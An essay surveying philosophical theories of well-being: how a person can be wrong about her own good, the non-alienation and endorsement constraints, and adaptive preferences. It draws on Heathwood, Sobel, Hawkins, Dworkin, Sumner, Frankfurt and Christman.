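# How a person can discover what is good for her, and how others can infer what she values

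## What does it mean for something to be good for a person, and how can she be wrong about it?

Well-being is what makes a person's life go better for her. Philosophers also call it welfare or prudential value, and they have argued since Plato about what it consists in. How a person can find out what is good for her is a separate question. People marry, change careers and have children partly because they think it would be good for them, and some later decide they were wrong. Parents, doctors and governments act on views about what would be good for other people, usually with less evidence.

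"Good for" refers to well-being, which is a different concept from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but may or may not be good for the donor. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood stipulates that there are strong moral reasons against eating factory-farmed meat. He then imagines Korva, a student who loves meat, can get no other kind, and has just come to appreciate those reasons in a philosophy course. In one future she keeps eating meat, seldom thinks about the matter, and feels good about her life. In the other she gives up meat, secretly envies her friends, is constantly teased by her family and sees less of them, and becomes less healthy on a poorly planned diet. Heathwood expects readers to agree that the first life is better for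 Korva and the second is morally better. A follower of Aristotle, who held that virtue benefits the virtuous person, may deny that the first life is better for her. But he needs the distinction too, because his claim that being morally good is good for you would be trivial if the two phrases meant the same thing.

Happiness, in everyday speech, is mostly a passing state ("you look happy today"), and a person can be happy for an afternoon while her life goes badly. Even lasting happiness is not what "well-being" means. A National Geographic/Gallup study named Boulder, Colorado, the happiest place in the United States, and also claimed that its residents had the highest well-being and lived better lives than people in the other cities surveyed. Heathwood treats these as three separate claims. Happiness may be the only thing that makes a life go well for the person living it, but that is a theory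 that needs an argument. A life can also be good in ways that leave the person living it worse off, for instance by being morally admirable or full of meaning.

Many things are good for a person only because of their effects. Heathwood's test is to imagine her getting the thing without its usual effects. Someone who wins the lottery but immediately loses all the money in a bad investment gains nothing, and neither does someone with no teeth who keeps going to the dentist. The value of winning must therefore lie in what the money can buy, and the value of check-ups in the problems they prevent. Theories of well-being are about what is good for a person in itself, apart from its effects.

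### The main families of theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of what is good for a person into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A more recent kind, based on what people value, is distinct enough to count as a fourth.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, the value of a pleasure depended on its intensity and duration. If Bentham was right, a person learns what is good for her mainly by noticing how things feel, and she is better placed than anyone else to do so. Pleasures she has never had are harder to judge. John Stuart Mill, who thought some pleasures higher in quality than others, relied on "competent judges", people who had experienced both kinds and could say which they would choose. The standard objection to hedonism comes from Robert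 Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she actually wrote nothing. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. If he was right, a person needs to know more than how her life feels to know how well it is going.

On a desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The thing she wants has to happen, but *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) explains that she need not feel fulfilled when it does. On Nozick's machine, her desire to write a novel would go unfulfilled, however pleased she was. Only the things she wants for their own sake count. If she wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there, and then has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good when it falls. She therefore has to find out what she wants for its own sake and whether she has got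 it. Many desire theorists count only the desires that would survive full information, so on their view she also has to find out what the things she wants are really like.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. James Griffin's list contains accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Perfectionists, whom philosophers often place in the same family, derive the goods from an account of human nature. A person cannot learn what belongs on the list by surveying her own wants, so she has to think about cases. Heathwood, for example, asks whether health is good in itself by imagining a man who lies in a coma for two days and then dies, once with a perfectly healthy body below the neck and once with a slightly bruised kidney. The man seems no better off with the healthy kidney, so Heathwood removes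 health from the list of basic goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends this kind of evidence, which may look weak, on the ground that hedonists and desire theorists have nothing better, since their theories also rest in the end on reflective judgement. Goods chosen in this way may still not appeal to a particular person, and many philosophers therefore impose a non-alienation test, which requires that what is good for her connect with what engages or could engage her.

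The fourth family of theories still bases a person's good on her own outlook, but on her values rather than her desires. Valerie Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, argues that a person's life goes well to the extent that she succeeds by the standards of what she values, provided that her values suit her emotionally and that she can realise them together. To find out how someone is doing, Tiberius would ask what her core values are, how well she is succeeding by them, and whether she is likely to keep fulfilling them over the years if she continues on her present course. The answers need not identify one best life. A young woman who values meaningful work might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, though her options would be different after twenty years of practising law.

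### Ground and sign

All these theorists can agree that a person's desires are related to her good, but they disagree about how. Her desire for something may be a ground, meaning that it makes the thing good for her. Or it may be only a sign, meaning that it is evidence that the thing is good for her, as a clear medical test is evidence of health but not part of it.

Two cases in David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) show why the difference matters. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying. In the other, a man would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. People's actual desires are therefore unreliable signs of their good, since people can want things that would not benefit them and have no desire for things that would.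 It is also hard to believe that these desires are what make things good for them. If they were, the marriage would be good for the woman simply because she longed for it.

What the ground is instead, the cases leave open. A hedonist will point to the misery of the marriage and the pleasure of the fruit. Sobel, who defends a desire theory, thinks that the ground is still desire, but informed desire: what the woman would want if she knew what the marriage would be like, and what the man would want if he knew the taste. (Some philosophers put the question to an idealised adviser, an imagined version of the person with full information and sound reasoning, who says what her actual self should want.)

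David Enoch suspects that correcting desires with information treats them as signs of what is good. We improve a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, there would be no point in improving the watch. Enoch asks why we would improve desires, then, unless they too are instruments for detecting something independent of them. Sobel answers that the information is about the option, not its value. Someone who wants a thing under a false description wants it only as she imagines it, and correcting the description shows whether she wants the thing itself. That seems a fair reply to the charge that desire theorists have no reason of their own to care about information. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a real desire theory must count only desires that the person actually has. Suppose a man doesn't want pineapple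 but would if he knew the taste. On the entry's view, anyone who thinks pineapple would benefit him holds an objective theory and is using his hypothetical desire as evidence. The remaining disagreement is over whether the fact that he would want pineapple makes it good for him or is only a sign that it is.

What a person would want if she knew more is not always good for her as she is. Griffin says he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now would be no favour, because he would first have to train his palate. The man in Sobel's case, by contrast, will like pineapple at the first bite.

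Economists have had the same dispute. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, held that welfare consists of states of mind and used people's desires, measured in money, to gauge those states indirectly. Heathwood recounts that later welfare economists came to equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, Daniel Hausman (2012) argues for treating preferences as evidence again, because people's preferring something can be evidence that it is good for them without making it so. A helper who takes this view has to ask how good the evidence is in her setting, since its reliability can vary from one setting to another.

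### Ways of being wrong

The simplest mistake is about the means to what a person wants. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix it from a bottle that contains petrol. Every theory of well-being allows for this mistake, and learning what is in the bottle would correct it. A person can also be ignorant of the consequences of getting what she wants. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so his mistake is not about means. A desire theorist can still say that eating the pie would be good for him in itself but bad on balance, because being ill would frustrate many of his other desires.

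A person can also be ignorant of what an option is like. A standard example is an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age. He could leave to work as a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to stay because he has no conception of the alternatives. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, asked for a forecast "emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the desired thing would be like. A written description of kitchen work would help the monk somewhat, but he would still lack the emotional part. The pineapple case involves the same kind of ignorance, and so does the sweetheart case, on the natural reading.

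Even someone who has lived with an option may misread her own response to it. She may mistake relief at finishing a task for enjoyment of the task, or blame her job for a low mood that comes from lack of sleep. Tiberius observes that a person's emotions, motivations and judgements sometimes conflict, so a woman may sincerely judge that her choir matters to her and yet dread every rehearsal. Either the judgement or the dread could be mistaken. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, treats disappointment as a clue. If a person gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, perhaps she never wanted it for its own sake. On that reading, the woman who marries her sweetheart was mistaken about her own desire as well as about him. Disappointment isn't conclusive evidence, however, because she may have had the desire and then lost it.

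The remaining possibility is that she knows the means, the option and her own feelings, but wants the wrong things. John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Is counting grass good for him?

An objective list theorist can say that the life of Rawls's grass-counting mathematician is not good for him, or not very good, since he lacks friendship and achievement. A hedonist has to allow that his life goes well if he enjoys it enough. For the hedonist, a person's ends are wrong only when she pursues for its own sake something that brings her no pleasure. On the simplest desire theory, nobody can have the wrong ultimate ends, except in the sense that satisfying one desire may keep a person from satisfying her other desires. A theorist of informed desire can call an end mistaken if knowledge would extinguish the desire for it, but Heathwood doubts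 that knowledge would always do so, and the mathematician may already know everything about grass. Heathwood suggests that people who recoil from the case are noticing that the life is meaningless, which is compatible with its being good for the man who leads it.

Tiberius allows for more error than the desire theorist and less than the objective list theorist. She thinks a person's values can be wrong for her, judged by her other values and her abilities. For someone with anorexia nervosa, the value of thinness competes with health and with life, without which she cannot fulfil any values. Jane, another of Tiberius's examples, values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, but she has no talent for it. Her underlying values are sound, and she needs a different way of living by them. The contented grass-counter's values seem to meet this standard, provided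 that counting grass does not keep him from anything else he values.

### Preferences and values

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four everyday uses of the word "preference": for what someone enjoys more, what she judges better, the favour a hiring policy shows to some group, and what she chooses from a menu. He argues that economists mostly mean, and should mean, a ranking of options that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. Hausman and Michael McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that even when they are, false beliefs may lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

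A value is something that a person cares about stably, treats as a reason and would defend on reflection. Tiberius gives the example of a mother who values being a parent. She plans time with her child, enjoys it, minds missing the ballet recital, and thinks about how she is doing as a parent when she asks herself how her life is going. Not every preference expresses a value, since someone who prefers the window seat may have no further view on the matter.

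Other people have no direct access to either, so they work from evidence. A stated preference is one they infer from what a person says, and a revealed preference is one they infer from what she chooses. An economist who measures how much people want cleaner air by how much they will pay for it is relying on signs in the sense explained above.

A person's value, preference, revealed preference and stated preference can all differ on a single evening. Suppose a woman values playing the cello. She has played since school, arranges her week around it and would be sorry to become someone who had given it up. This Friday she is tired, and her preference, all things considered, is to go swimming rather than practise or do anything else. But she wrongly believes that the pool closes early on Fridays, so she stays in and watches a film. A neighbour who knows the pool is open sees her at home and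 concludes that she prefers films to swimming, which is her revealed preference. On Monday a colleague asks what she would most have liked to do, and she politely gives a stated preference for going to his party. As far as anyone in the story knows, the party might have done her the most good.

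## Can something be good for a person if she cares nothing for it?

In "Facts and Values" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton wrote that whatever is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what he would find attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Railton called it "intolerably alienated" to imagine that a person's good might fail to engage him at all, and philosophers who impose a non-alienation test usually cite this remark. He did not think the same held for every kind of value judgement. For instance, a person may be obliged to repay a debt even if he feels no desire to.

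Hedonists, desire theorists and even some objective list theorists try to respect Railton's requirement that there be "a connection" between what is good for a person and how she responds to it. Railton did not settle what kind of response she must have, when she must have it, or whether she must respond to the good thing itself or only to something about it.

### What the remark requires

Dale Dorsey defends a strict version of the resonance constraint in "Why Should Welfare 'Fit'?" (2017). On his version, a thing is good in itself for a person only if she values that very thing, though her valuing it may not be enough. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, takes Dorsey to mean an attitude closer to approval than to a warm feeling. On that reading, a woman who judges that her choir matters meets the constraint even if she dreads every rehearsal,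 but a woman who loves to sing and attaches no importance to singing does not.

Internalism about a person's good is, roughly, the view that nothing can improve her life in itself unless she is capable of caring about it. Connie Rosati's "two-tier" version, in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), allows a less direct connection between a person's good and what she cares about. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains what it requires. Suppose leaving the law would be best for a certain lawyer. Then two things must be true. First, if she were in ideal conditions for judging her own good, and considered her actual situation as someone about to step into it, she would want her actual self to leave. Second, when she is clear-headed and in an ordinary state (not asleep, drunk, delusional, intensely emotional or clinically depressed), she cares about what she would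 want in those ideal conditions. She may still have no wish to leave, because she is connected to her good through her respect for her idealised self's judgement. Whether that judgement would be correct is a separate question.

Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, thinks that Dorsey strays too far from Railton's wording by replacing "engage" with "value" and "a connection" with an attitude aimed directly at the good thing. Under Fanciullo's own engagement constraint, a thing is good in itself for a person only if her having it involves some positive feeling in connection with it. Enjoying reality television and yearning for a cigarette both count as such feelings. Suppose a man has had much joy and affection from his friends but does not value friendship. Dorsey has to deny that friendship is good for him, while Fanciullo can say that it is good for him and that his values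 are odd. The reluctant choir member, however, meets Fanciullo's constraint only if something about the choir, perhaps the concerts, gives her some pleasure.

Fanciullo rejects the seemingly simpler test of whether a person has any motive to pursue the thing, citing a case from Warren Quinn. In it, a man has a bare disposition to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear music and sees nothing good in a radio's being on. He has a motive of a kind, but it is hard to believe that turning on each radio makes him better off. Everyone who acts intentionally has a motive in this thin sense, so almost anything a person actually does would pass the test. The case also counts against the simplest desire theory, which implies that the man benefits whenever a radio comes on. Heathwood, himself a desire theorist, has argued that only desires with some felt attraction matter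 for well-being.

### The argument from Ann's case

Fanciullo's main example is Ann. Her job feels tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative and toxic, and her religion shames and demeans her. An argument for the constraint can start from her:

1. Nothing about Ann's job, family or religion engages her.
2. Her job, family and religion are not good for her in themselves.
3. The best explanation is that nothing about them engages her.
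4. The same explanation holds for other people and other candidate goods.
5. So a thing is good in itself for a person only if something about it engages her.

Ann's job may still pay her rent, since the claim is only that it is not good for her in itself. Even so, some philosophers would disagree. John Finnis, whom Alwood quotes, holds that taking part in a basic good such as knowledge is good "as far as it goes" even when it is "emotionally dry". Dorsey defends a constraint of this kind but thinks that intuition alone cannot justify it, because too many intuitions conflict with it. Hawkins replies that people seldom have both sets of intuitions, and that those who accept the constraint rarely find the supposed counterexamples convincing. If so, the argument from intuition will persuade few people who are not already inclined to agree.

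The explanation in terms of engagement is weaker than it looks, because Ann's family really is manipulative. An objective list theorist can say that her family does her no good because she lacks close personal relations, whatever she feels. Hawkins has a clearer case. Samia writes for a newspaper to make a living, and there is nothing obviously wrong with the job. But she gets no pleasure from writing, sees no value in it, and is left depressed and drained. It is very hard to believe that being a writer is good in itself for Samia now. A list theorist could still answer that the writing does her some good, which her low spirits outweigh. To rule out that answer, we would have to imagine that she felt indifferent to her work. The intuition that writing isn't good for her is then probably a little weaker, though it does not go away.

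The way philosophers in rival camps have revised their theories gives some support to the step from a few cases to all goods. Desire theorists turned to informed desires partly because people often get what they wanted and then see no value in it. Shelly Kagan, who is sympathetic to objective theories, found it unappealing that on such theories he could be extremely well off, with all the right goods in his life, and yet "utterly miserable". He considered the view that such goods benefit a person only if he enjoys them. Hawkins takes these revisions as signs that something like the constraint was already influencing these philosophers. But Kagan's worry concerns a whole life, so one could meet it by giving misery a great deal of weight, without requiring engagement for every benefit.

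Fanciullo uses the constraint to decide what belongs on an objective list. He keeps play, friendship and happiness, since nobody can have them without some positive feeling. He removes knowledge, because a person may know some inane fact and feel nothing about it, and he removes religion because of people like Ann. The constraint doesn't require these removals. If the constraint is correct, a piece of knowledge does no good in itself to someone who is indifferent to it, but it may still be good for someone who delights in it, as on the view Kagan considered.

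### Infants, enjoyment and depression

Babies, cats and dogs do not seem able to value anything. If Dorsey's constraint applied to them, nothing would be good for them, which is absurd. Some philosophers therefore limit the constraint to creatures that can value, and hold different theories of well-being for infants and adults. Fanciullo objects that we seem to mean the same thing when we say happiness is good for a baby and good for us. Rosati's version, as stated, has a similar problem, because a baby has no attitude toward what she would want in ideal conditions.

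A baby can enjoy being fed, so the engagement constraint allows that feeding is good for her. Her health is harder to fit with the constraint, because she can be healthy without feeling anything about it. Fanciullo cites the health of infants as a counterexample to Dorsey, so he would probably have to say that health is good for a baby because it makes hours of contentment possible.

A woman might spend her days eating, dancing, reading and playing, and enjoy all of it without valuing any of these experiences. On Dorsey's constraint, her life contains no well-being, and she would have been no worse off staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo finds it more plausible that her enjoyment did her at least some good, and most people would surely agree. A defender of Dorsey could reply that someone who keeps going back to the dance floor must value dancing, but then "valuing" means little more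 than liking, and Dorsey's constraint becomes close to Fanciullo's.

Depression is a harder case for all of these views. Hawkins describes a man so severely depressed that he feels no pleasure, values nothing and cannot respond to his family, who love him and are trying to get him into treatment. She doubts that anyone still self-aware is ever quite so unresponsive, but some people come close. Dorsey's and Fanciullo's constraints both imply that nothing is good in itself for this man at present. Rosati's may not, because she sets clinical depression aside and asks what he would care about in an ordinary state of mind.

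Hawkins accepts the implication and argues that it is harmless. She distinguishes the good a person has now from the good she could come to have, and applies the constraint only to the first. So treatment is a good choice for the depressed man, because it could lead to years in which people and activities engage him again. His family have reason to help him get it even if he doesn't see the point. Hawkins says that their love does not in itself benefit him today, but that they should keep offering it because it may eventually get through to him. She seems right about treatment. Her answer about love is more disputable, though his family should do the same things whether or not it is correct. Many people would say that even on his worst day, a man whose family loves him is better off than a man nobody loves.

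According to Hawkins, something a person is aware of can be good for her so long as she has an "ongoing positive engagement" with it that shows fairly regularly in her thoughts and feelings. She need not respond to it at every moment. The cellist who would rather swim on a tired Friday still has that engagement with the cello. A person can also benefit from something she knows nothing about, if she would have responded positively had she known. So a mother may be better off from the moment her estranged son recovers from an illness, even if the news takes a month to reach her.

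### The objections of Sarch and Alwood

In *Internalism about a person's good*, Sarch (2010) concludes that none of Rosati's five arguments for internalism succeeds, though he considers her case the most comprehensive available. He agrees with her that her two-tier version would be the best way to state the idea, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

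Hawkins, who rejects Rosati's version for her own reasons, gives an example that shows how a theory of well-being can conflict with it. Miserable Maud is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, the best life open to Maud contains far more pleasure than she has now, and she would have to change her religious outlook to reach it. Rosati's version then requires Maud to care about what she would want in the conditions that are in fact best for judging her own good. But people disagree about which conditions those are. Maud may defer only to judgements that start from her faith, in which case she won't care what a better-informed Maud would want. The same difficulty would arise for other theories of well-being with different people.

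A defender of the non-alienation test can concede that the five arguments for it are bad, since the test could still be correct and the intuition about Samia does not depend on them. Hawkins also points out that Sarch does not consider a constraint that applies only to the good a person has now. Hedonism can meet that constraint even in Maud's case, because when she does feel some pleasure despite her defences, she welcomes it emotionally, however strongly she disapproves. This does mean giving up the hope that every sane person has at least some motive to pursue what would be best for her, which Hawkins does without regret.

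Alwood thinks that philosophers have failed to distinguish several claims: that a person's good must fit her, that she cannot be alienated from it, that it cannot leave her unmoved, and that she has authority over what it is. He thinks everyone should reject the claim about alienation. He imagines John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John gets some mundane thing he wants and admits this, but insists that it does nothing for him. If desire theories are right that getting what he wants benefits him, John has benefited without knowing it. If he always makes this mistake, he is alienated from his own good. Every other theory of well-being faces a similar case, because whichever theory is true, someone can be dogmatic about a false one.

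Alwood finds it plausible that nobody benefits from what completely alienates her. He rejects only the stronger claim that a benefit excludes any substantial alienation, so it is no objection to him that John, who did at least want the thing, is not completely alienated. A better reply is that, so far, John is alienated only in his opinions. Railton wrote about what would engage a person, and a good dinner may thoroughly engage a man who maintains that dinners are worthless. Alwood then supposes that John's feelings are as detached from his good as his opinions are. But in that case, a desire theorist who insists that John benefits is making the same claim about him as about the man with the radios, and it is just as hard to believe.

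So the objection refutes any test that relies on a person's own verdict about her good, but not a test that relies on her feelings. Alwood defends a test of the second kind, on which a thing is good for a person only if she has some positive feeling about it. He notes that this test does not favour desire theories, although Railton's remark is the standard reason for preferring them to objective ones. The hedonist view that pleasure is good for people whatever their attitude to it passes easily. Railton's own theory, on which a person's good is what an idealised adviser would want for her, fails because she might get what the adviser wants and feel nothing.

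Alwood's test is stricter than Hawkins's, because Alwood thinks the mother gains nothing until she hears about her son. He appeals to the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you, and to the thought that nobody can benefit after death. His opponents point to Nozick's experience machine and to people who want to accomplish something rather than feel that they have. The dispute has little practical effect for someone examining her own life, because she can only examine what she knows about.

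### What a person can learn from her own indifference

If a person has had something for a good while, knows it well and can still respond to other things, but finds nothing in it that draws her, it is probably not good for her in itself at present, unless Finnis is right. She may still have reason to keep it, as Samia does while she needs the salary.

Something a person cares nothing for now may still become good for her later. Hawkins contrasts Samia with Maria, a gifted beginner who would flourish as a writer if she could endure the excruciating first years. Maria gets nothing out of writing now, but she should continue because what she would eventually gain is worth the wait.

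A person's indifference to something she has not yet had is even weaker evidence that it would not be good for her. Martha, another of Hawkins's characters, is an artist with recurrent depression who rightly suspects that the depression improves her art. A medication would end her depressive spells and make healthy relationships possible, but it would also alter her personality slightly and make her a much less creative artist. Hawkins stipulates that life on the medication would be the best one open to Martha, but thinks that even an accurate description of it might not attract her at all, because she cannot identify with the woman she would become.

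On a given Monday morning, Samia, Maria, and a writer who is depressed or has slept badly for a month may all feel the same about their work. To tell which condition she is in, each has to compare how she feels about writing with how she feels about other things and at other times.

To tell depression from a job that doesn't suit her, Samia can compare how she feels at work with how she feels in the rest of her life. A poor fit usually affects only her feelings about work, so if she is lively at dinner with friends and listless at her desk, the problem is probably the job. If she has also lost interest in friends, food and music, she can learn very little from her indifference to writing about whether writing suits her, and she has reason to seek treatment before she decides to change careers. This comparison can mislead, because a bad job can lower a person's mood everywhere, as Samia's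 may be doing. It helps to know whether the job or the low mood came first, and whether her interest in other things returns during a few weeks away from work.

Tiredness should lift with rest. If the cellist wants to play again after a quiet weekend, her reluctance on Friday was probably just tiredness. But if she keeps putting off practice for months, even when well rested, something else must explain it, and she may have stopped caring about the cello.

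Unfamiliarity is the hardest to rule out, because a beginner has not yet met most of what skilled people enjoy. She can look for small pleasures that arrive as her skill grows, such as a paragraph that comes out right, and for signs of aptitude that other people can confirm. She can also ask whether she sees any value in the work on days when she hates doing it, since Samia sees none. Hawkins can stipulate that Maria will thrive, but no real beginner has that guarantee. A hard path is good for her only if it eventually leads to things she responds to, so she would do well to decide in advance how long to give it and what she would expect to enjoy by then.

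## Is a life good for a person if she endorses it?

A person endorses her life, an activity or one of her desires when she approves of it on reflection. Approval differs from enjoyment, since a man may enjoy an evening at the casino and still wish he were not a gambler. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it. L. W. Sumner thought that endorsement was sufficient under certain conditions: a life goes well for a person if she is satisfied with it and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Someone who rejects both claims can still treat endorsement as a sign of what is good for a person, though it is a more reliable sign in some people than in others.

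People also approve of things for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes a political dissident who cares about democratic reform above all else and protests in public, knowing the state will execute her for it. She endorses the protest wholeheartedly, but for her country's sake. Even by her own values, her life would probably have been better for her if she had stayed at home and lived to eighty. So when a person says she approves of her life, it is worth finding out whether she thinks it is good for her or only admirable.

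### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

In "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990), Dworkin compares two views of how a person's approval affects what is good for her. On the additive view, friendship or achievement is good for her anyway, and her approval makes it better. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin defends, friendship or achievement does her no good unless she approves of it. He imagines a misanthrope whom many people love but who thinks their love is worthless, and he doubts that their love makes the man's life much better. Dworkin's endorsement constraint requires the misanthrope to judge that the love is worth having, while a warm feeling would be enough to satisfy the engagement constraint.

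Dworkin wanted the constraint to rule out critical paternalism, the attempt to make people live in ways they see no value in. If prayer does nothing for an atheist until he endorses it, forcing him to pray is self-defeating. Dworkin called seat belt laws volitional paternalism, because they usually help people do something they already want to do, which is stay alive. He allowed that endorsement can come later, as when parents make a child practise the piano and she grows up glad of it, but he did not count endorsement that comes from hypnosis or fear.

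In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, Wilkinson (2003) argues that for some important kinds of mistake, the constraint is either hard to believe or too narrow to rule out all the paternalism Dworkin opposes. Suppose a violinist has close friends in her orchestra and plays superbly, but thinks her place there is worthless because she falsely believes the conductor took her on out of pity. It is hard to believe that her mistake cancels the benefit. Dworkin could say that a refusal to endorse something cancels its benefit only if the refusal doesn't rest on such a mistake. But then the constraint would no longer protect anyone whose refusal does, and a paternalist will say this is true of nearly everyone he wants to coerce.

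Wilkinson also argues that no reading of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds. A man might love the poems he writes at thirty and despise them at sixty. If his later opinion decides whether they were good for him, he can undo decades of benefit by changing his mind in old age. Derek Parfit gave the example of poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse over time. If the man's opinion at the time decides it, then by the same rule the child at the piano gained nothing from her practice, however glad of it she is now.

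Dworkin's main argument for the endorsement constraint appeals to integrity, the value of living by one's own convictions. Wilkinson replies that integrity does not support Dworkin's case against paternalism, because others cannot directly damage a person's integrity in the ordinary sense of the word. For example, a man whom soldiers drag into a church has not betrayed his convictions.

The misanthrope may still seem to support Dworkin, probably because most readers picture a man who is unmoved by affection. If he instead cheers up whenever his friends visit, he is like Fanciullo's man who enjoys his friends without valuing friendship, and their love seems good for him whatever he thinks of it.

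### Sumner's authentic happiness

Sumner holds in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that well-being consists in authentic happiness. By happiness he means satisfaction with one's life, which involves both finding it rewarding and judging that it meets one's standards. Happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. In his best-known example, a woman is happy for years with a partner she believes to be devoted, when in fact he is unfaithful and using her. Her satisfaction during those years is not informed, because the truth would have changed it. Sumner leaves it to her to decide, once she finds out, whether the years were a sham or whether she had a good time and doesn't much care about the deception.

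Sumner's account respects a person's authority over her own life without making her infallible. Raibley lists several problems with views of this kind. A woman who is very hard to please may have friends, achievements and plenty of pleasure but still be dissatisfied with her life, and it seems wrong to conclude from this that her life is going badly. Someone who never assesses her life would apparently have no level of well-being. A defender of Sumner might answer that she would be satisfied if she thought about it, but people's judgments about how satisfied they are shift with the standard of comparison they happen to have in mind. A person can also become more satisfied simply by lowering her standards. If circumstances or other people have lowered them for her, Sumner has to rely on the requirement that her satisfaction be autonomous, so he needs to say which of her attitudes are really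 her own.

### Second-order desires and the regress

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People have first-order desires, such as a desire for a drug, and second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt says that when the addict gives in, he can truthfully claim that a force other than his own moved him. On this account, a person's higher-order desires show which of her lower-order desires are truly her own.

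Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is just one more desire. The addict's craving is also his, so we need a reason to treat his second-order desire as what he really wants. If the reason is that he has a third-order desire in its favour, the same problem arises for that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt later compared the process to checking a sum, where a person who has checked her arithmetic and has no remaining doubt can stop without being arbitrary. This shows how the regress can end, but not that her conclusion is a good guide to her well-being, since she may lack doubts because somebody taught her not to have them.

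Two cases from Nomy Arpaly, which Raibley discusses, illustrate the difficulty. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian and is horrified. She disowns her desires for women and wants never to act on them, so by Frankfurt's test those desires are not truly hers. The other case starts with Christine Korsgaard's description of someone who sees a piece of cake, reflects on her desire for it, decides that it isn't worth the calories and walks away with a sense of dignity. Arpaly points out that these could be the thoughts of a woman with severe anorexia who weighs under eighty-five pounds. Both women reflect and reach a settled view, but the desire each rejects is probably the better guide to her good. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith writes that "There is no second-order magic". People can make the same mistakes about their desires as they make about everything else.

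Raibley still thinks that a person's considered values are usually a good guide to what would benefit her, because they usually take in a good deal of information, figure in her plans, and fit her emotions well enough to keep her going when things are difficult. Lynn's considered values don't fit her emotions in this way, so they are poor evidence of what would benefit her. This seems a better answer to Watson than Frankfurt's, though it makes the authority of a person's reflection depend on how well it works.

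### Adaptive preferences

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one formed when wants shrink to fit limited options. Elster thought this happens without the fox noticing, so it differs from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as a dancer with a bad knee might set out to love teaching. It also differs from learning. A fox who had tasted the grapes and disliked them would still refuse them if someone lowered the vine, but Elster's fox would probably want them again.

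Amartya Sen argued that the very poor, and women in households that put men first, often adapt over a lifetime, learning to take pleasure in small comforts because constant longing would be unbearable. Measuring their well-being by their contentment would then miss how deprived they are. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the worst of the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, and Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. The survey does not prove that the widows had come to want less, since some may not have cared to complain to a stranger.

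We cannot detect this kind of adaptation from a person's present endorsement of her life. Suppose two sisters-in-law, Asha and Meena, keep house for the same family, eat after the men, and say on reflection that they want nothing more. Asha once lived alone in a city, earned her own money and found that she liked home better. Meena longed to stay at school when she was twelve, but was told for years that this was shameful and eventually stopped wanting it. The two women may now have the same desires, feel the same way about those desires and be equally satisfied with their lives. More reflection may not reveal the difference either, because whatever limited Meena's desires probably also shaped the standards by which she judges them.

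The fact that Meena adapted her wants to her options does not by itself show that something went wrong. A climber who loses a leg and comes to love painting has done the same, and her friends will be glad for her.

### Christman's historical test

John Christman proposes to look at how the desire arose. In the version in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), a desire is a person's own only if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. She is alienated from a desire, in his sense, if she feels and judges that she cannot accept it as part of her life story; finding fault with it is not enough. She need not actually have done this reflecting, but the result has to hold up in a variety of circumstances, and nothing may distort her thinking, as drugs or a violent rage would.

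Christman's test is for autonomy, and a person can autonomously want something that ruins her. But if Sumner is right that satisfaction counts toward her well-being only when it is autonomous, we can use the test to judge how seriously to take her endorsement of her life. If Meena remembered the years of shaming and was appalled by their effect on her, we would have reason to discount her contentment.

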